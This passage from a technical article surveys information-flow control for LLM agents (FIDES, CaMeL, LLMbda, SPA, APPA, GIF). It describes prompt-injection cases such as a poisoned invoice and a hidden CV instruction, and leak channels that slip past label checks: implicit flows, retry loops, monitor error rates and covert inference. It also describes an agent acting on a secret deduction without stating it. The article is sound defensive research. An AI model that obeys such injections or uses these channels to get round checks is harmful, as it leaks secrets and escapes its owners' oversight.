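2. The agent reads an email from Priya that previews the quarterly sales figures. Its permitted readers are Alex and Priya.
3. The agent reads an email from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet authorised to see them. Its permitted readers are Alex and Marco.
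4. Only Alex is on both lists, so anything the model now writes is for Alex alone.
5. The model drafts a reply to Marco and requests the email tool.
6. The policy check compares the recipient with the label. Marco is not a permitted reader, so the program blocks the email or asks Alex to approve it.

If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would have been on both lists and the agent could have replied without asking.

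The check ignores the reply's content. It would stop even a message that merely thanked Marco, because the model wrote it after reading Priya's email. In return, the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on how cleverly it words a leak.

Integrity labels work similarly against injected instructions. In another of Microsoft's examples, an attacker uses a post in a public code repository to request information from a private one. Once an agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it from posting publicly. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption.

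### What FIDES and CaMeL leave open

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that tracks these labels. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature (Microsoft, 2026).

FIDES can hide data from the model that plans the task. If a user asks it to forward three emails as a chat message, the planning model receives only a variable name in place of their text. It passes that name to the message tool, so instructions hidden in the emails cannot change the plan. If the user wants a summary, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the emails. The system can restrict this model's answer to yes or no, so that an attacker can influence the plan by at most one bit.

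Costa and colleagues proved that label tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which requires that, for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the secrets does not change the effect on public data. This property does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of sequence. Suppose an agent publishes two public documents in an order that depends on a bank balance. Both documents keep their public labels, but the order reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call that might write public data after one that might read a secret. Their proof treats the model as deterministic.

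CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model whenever it needs to extract something from a document. An injected instruction can change a value but not the program. The interpreter also records each value's sources and permitted readers, and a policy function checks them before every tool call.

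*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features inherited from Python, such as exceptions, prevent strong guarantees about information flow. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a specific leak, which a program of this form illustrates:

```
rich := true
tmp := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send email
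```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. If the balance is high, tmp becomes false and secret. The program then skips the assignment to rich, which stays true and public, so the email goes out. If the balance is low, tmp stays true and public, and rich becomes false. In both cases rich is labeled public, but its value reveals whether the balance is high.

The loop that retries failed programs runs outside CaMeL's label tracking and can also leak information. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one bit, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

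### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to prevent such leaks. Every value has a label, and the conversation with the model has the combined label of all the messages sent. A program can copy a conversation, use the copy for untrusted material and then discard it. Any code the model returns runs under the conversation's label. LLMbda also stops a program that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

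Using the proof checker Lean, they proved a form of noninterference for every LLMbda program. Since a model's replies vary, the theorem concerns probabilities:

- Take an observer who sees only values up to some label, and two starting points that look the same to that observer.
- Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the program, started from each, ends with the visible outcome q. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run can be blocked or never finish.
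- Then there are numbers ω(q), adding up to at most 1, such that μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

If the program always finishes, both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be identical. Otherwise they may differ, but the statistical distance between them is never more than the average probability of not finishing. For example, a program might output "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time with one secret, but with another output "yes" 60% of the time and otherwise never finish. The theorem allows this, with ω equal to 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". If the second secret instead produced "yes" 70% of the time, the values of ω would have to add up to at least 1.1, so no LLMbda program can behave that way.

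The proof constructs ω from a modified execution that skips each computation as soon as its label goes above what the observer may see. The modified execution cannot depend on the secret, and it reaches every visible outcome at least as often as the original.

The theorem assumes that the model's replies depend only on the conversation the program sends, but it doesn't require the model to be honest, competent or resistant to prompt injection. For the theorem to protect a real system, the developer must also label data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their proof treats tools and data sources as parts of the program, although real ones are separate from it. The theorem also compares two runs of the same model, so it treats anything the model learned in training as public.

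A programmer can relabel untrusted data as trusted, for instance to use an email's category as the subject of a reply. A second theorem shows that this never weakens the protection of secrets, but it can still let an attack through. In a banking test with three models, an LLMbda agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

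### Agents that remember

An agent that keeps data between tasks has to keep the data's labels too. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker put a false account number in the invoice, the saved details redirect the payment.

SPA stores each result with its labels and shows the planning model only a description of the result. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker follows the labels through the plan. If a condition depends on a secret, every step in both branches inherits the secret label, so the checker also tracks what skipping a branch could reveal. SPA never sends a rejected plan back for revision, because a series of small changes could eventually get an unsafe plan past the checker.

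Label checks can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The banking tasks come from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, and both banking agents used GPT-5.2.

| System and test | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking tasks | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| LLMbda agent, banking tasks | not tested | 75.0 |
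| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0 | 29.0 |
| SPA, linked series of AgentDojo tasks | 62.5 | 35.3 |

The LLMbda agent did better partly because it could relabel untrusted data in its plans. Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's loss to the integrity checks, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. With the checks on, attacks succeeded in none of the ordinary AgentDojo cases and 0.2% of the linked ones.

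### Labels that only rise

An agent's context label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads. With five possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can tighten at most six times. After the sixth, the agent's context is untrusted and nobody may receive what the agent writes. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) proved in *APPA* that once a label blocks a release, further reading cannot unblock it.

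One remedy is isolation, as when FIDES hides data in variables. Another is approved release, in which someone with authority permits an exception. APPA combines the two with a search for a way forward. When it blocks a call, it looks for registered steps that would make the call permissible:

- completing a prerequisite, such as a legal review;
- obtaining approval for this exact call;
- applying a trusted transformation, such as removing personal details from a document;
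- reading the restricted material in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the agent that the system can discard.

A support agent might use a child branch to read an untrusted web page. The child returns only a ticket number, a severity level from a fixed list and the name of the affected component. The main agent never reads the page, so it can still update internal databases. The owner must first decide that the returned fields are trustworthy, because an instruction on the page could make the child report the wrong severity.

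APPA also works out in advance what label a call would produce. Checking only the agent's label before the call would allow a tool to read a confidential ledger and email it in one step, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential.

An approval covers one call and leaves the labels unchanged, so the agent cannot reuse it. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Microsoft warns that people who receive too many requests become less careful. Models make mistakes, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tries to reduce the number of requests by showing the planning model the labels and policies, so that it can account for them in its plans.

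Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two sets of tasks. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, prompt and task set, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded episodes. With weak or no protection, between 30.0% and 69.2% of attacks succeeded. The 1,320 episodes repeat 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of office tasks, compared with 35.0% without the suggested remedies and 56.5% without child branches. Kravchenko and colleagues state that APPA does not guarantee noninterference. Secrets may leave the system, but only through releases that an authorised rule or person permits and the system logs.

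### Measuring influence inside the model

These designs restrict everything a model writes after reading a secret, even if the secret barely affected the output. Tracking would be more precise if engineers could separate the flows of information inside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an unsolved research problem, because a language model mixes all its inputs. Costa and colleagues describe work by Siddiqui and colleagues that avoids the problem by finding the messages that most influenced a reply and regenerating the reply from those alone. The new reply can then have a less restrictive label.

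Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, instead measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. They consider a rule of zero information flow too strict for language models because any token may slightly affect any later one. An analysis that looks for zero flow therefore either restricts almost everything or takes too much computation.

Their measure applies to a *span*, meaning a run of neighbouring tokens. Add random noise U to the span's embedding, with variance τ in every coordinate, and let Y be the token the model produces next. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between U and Y. It is too hard to calculate for a large model, so GIF replaces the model near the given prompt with a simple linear channel, for which the mutual information in bits is

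½ log₂ det(I + τM).

Here det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix, and M describes how strongly small changes to the span alter the next token's probabilities. Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that the true value is at most this figure plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof assumes that the model's internal response to a very small change is nearly linear.

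The figures for actual prompts are estimates because the method approximates M for large models. The proof also doesn't determine how much influence a policy should tolerate. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF estimated that the instruction contributed 82 bits to the model's recommendation, the employer's hiring criteria 27 bits and the remaining text 16 bits. These figures show which text had the most influence, but not how many bits of a secret an observer would learn.

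A local measure can also miss a large dependence. If the next token is either "yes" or "no", its sensitivity to small changes is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". This is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. If a model copies "A626" from its prompt with high probability, small noise may barely change the output, even though replacing A626 with B101 would change the answer completely. GIF detected nearly all the harmful flows in tests on three sets of tasks, so this weakness may seldom matter, but the theorem does not rule it out.

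### Why no check stops the deduction about mars

Suppose the company in the running example connects an agent to its database, and the user may read the replies to the queries computer(John) and office(John). The position of mars is secret, but the agent knows how the programmer defined office.

1. The agent reads that John uses mars and that he sits in A626. Both replies are labelled public.
2. The combination of two public labels is public.
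3. The model deduces that mars is in A626, and its conclusion inherits the public label.
4. The user asks where mars is. The check compares the user with the label and lets the answer through.

FIDES and CaMeL would find only public data in the message. SPA would allow the message even if the agent had read one reply on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because both would keep their public labels. No call would be blocked, so APPA would have nothing to recover from. The LLMbda theorem would still hold, because as long as the two replies stay the same, the agent's answer has the same probabilities wherever mars stands. GIF might show that both replies strongly influenced the answer, but a policy that protects secret text gives no grounds for blocking the influence of public text.

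Labelling John's office as secret would stop the answer, but the agent could then tell nobody where John sits.

These designs fail to police what a model infers from permitted inputs because their rule for combining labels never makes a result more restricted than its sources require. A more capable model can draw more conclusions from the same public documents, and these designs will label them all public.

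### Labelling combinations in advance

An owner can fix this by giving some combinations a stricter label than any of their parts. In the running example, a person's computer and office would each be public, but the two together would be secret. CaMeL already records the sources of every value, so a policy function could reject any message that draws on both. APPA's history rules could stop an agent that has looked up someone's computer from looking up that person's office.

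As in controlled query evaluation, the rule has to cover everything already received by the user and by anyone who might share answers with that user.

The repair also assumes that the owner knows which combinations are dangerous. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many to review one by one. General rules such as "any person's computer and office" shorten the list, but finding every such rule means solving the derivability problem for a reader whose background knowledge the owner can describe. A new model may contain more background knowledge, which could make new combinations dangerous.

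Finally, the rule about combinations works only if every part of a dangerous combination passes through the labelled system. If the model learned in training that John sits in A626, it can infer where the computer mars is once it reads that mars belongs to John. The label tracker then records only one public source, so the rule does not apply.

### Reviewing conclusions before they spread

An owner can classify each conclusion after a model draws it, instead of predicting which conclusions it might draw. This requires the system to keep the model's inputs separate from its inferences. The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built for their study of ChatGPT users works this way. It extracts facts from a person's messages, then draws inferences from those facts. Each inference has a confidence score, a sensitivity score and links to the messages it is based on.

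An agent could treat each new conclusion as unlabelled and refuse to store or send it until a reviewer labels it. The reviewer could mark "mars is in A626" as top secret even though both premises are public. A monitor can enforce this review requirement exactly, because it only has to check whether a review took place before each attempt to store or send a conclusion. APPA handles data from unlabelled tools in a similar way. When a sensitive action depends on such data, APPA blocks the action unless a registered procedure first supplies a label.

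The review may still be incorrect. The reviewer has to recognise a restricted conclusion in any wording, including a message from which a reader could work it out. A guard has the same task, so the reviewer has the same limits.

To keep refusals from revealing the secret, the reviewer should also block every statement that places a top-secret machine in a room, including wrong guesses.

Review also works only if the model writes down its conclusion. An agent that has worked out that mars is in A626 could send a technician there for an apparently unrelated reason. The reviewer would find no statement about mars, and the order to the technician would be labeled public.
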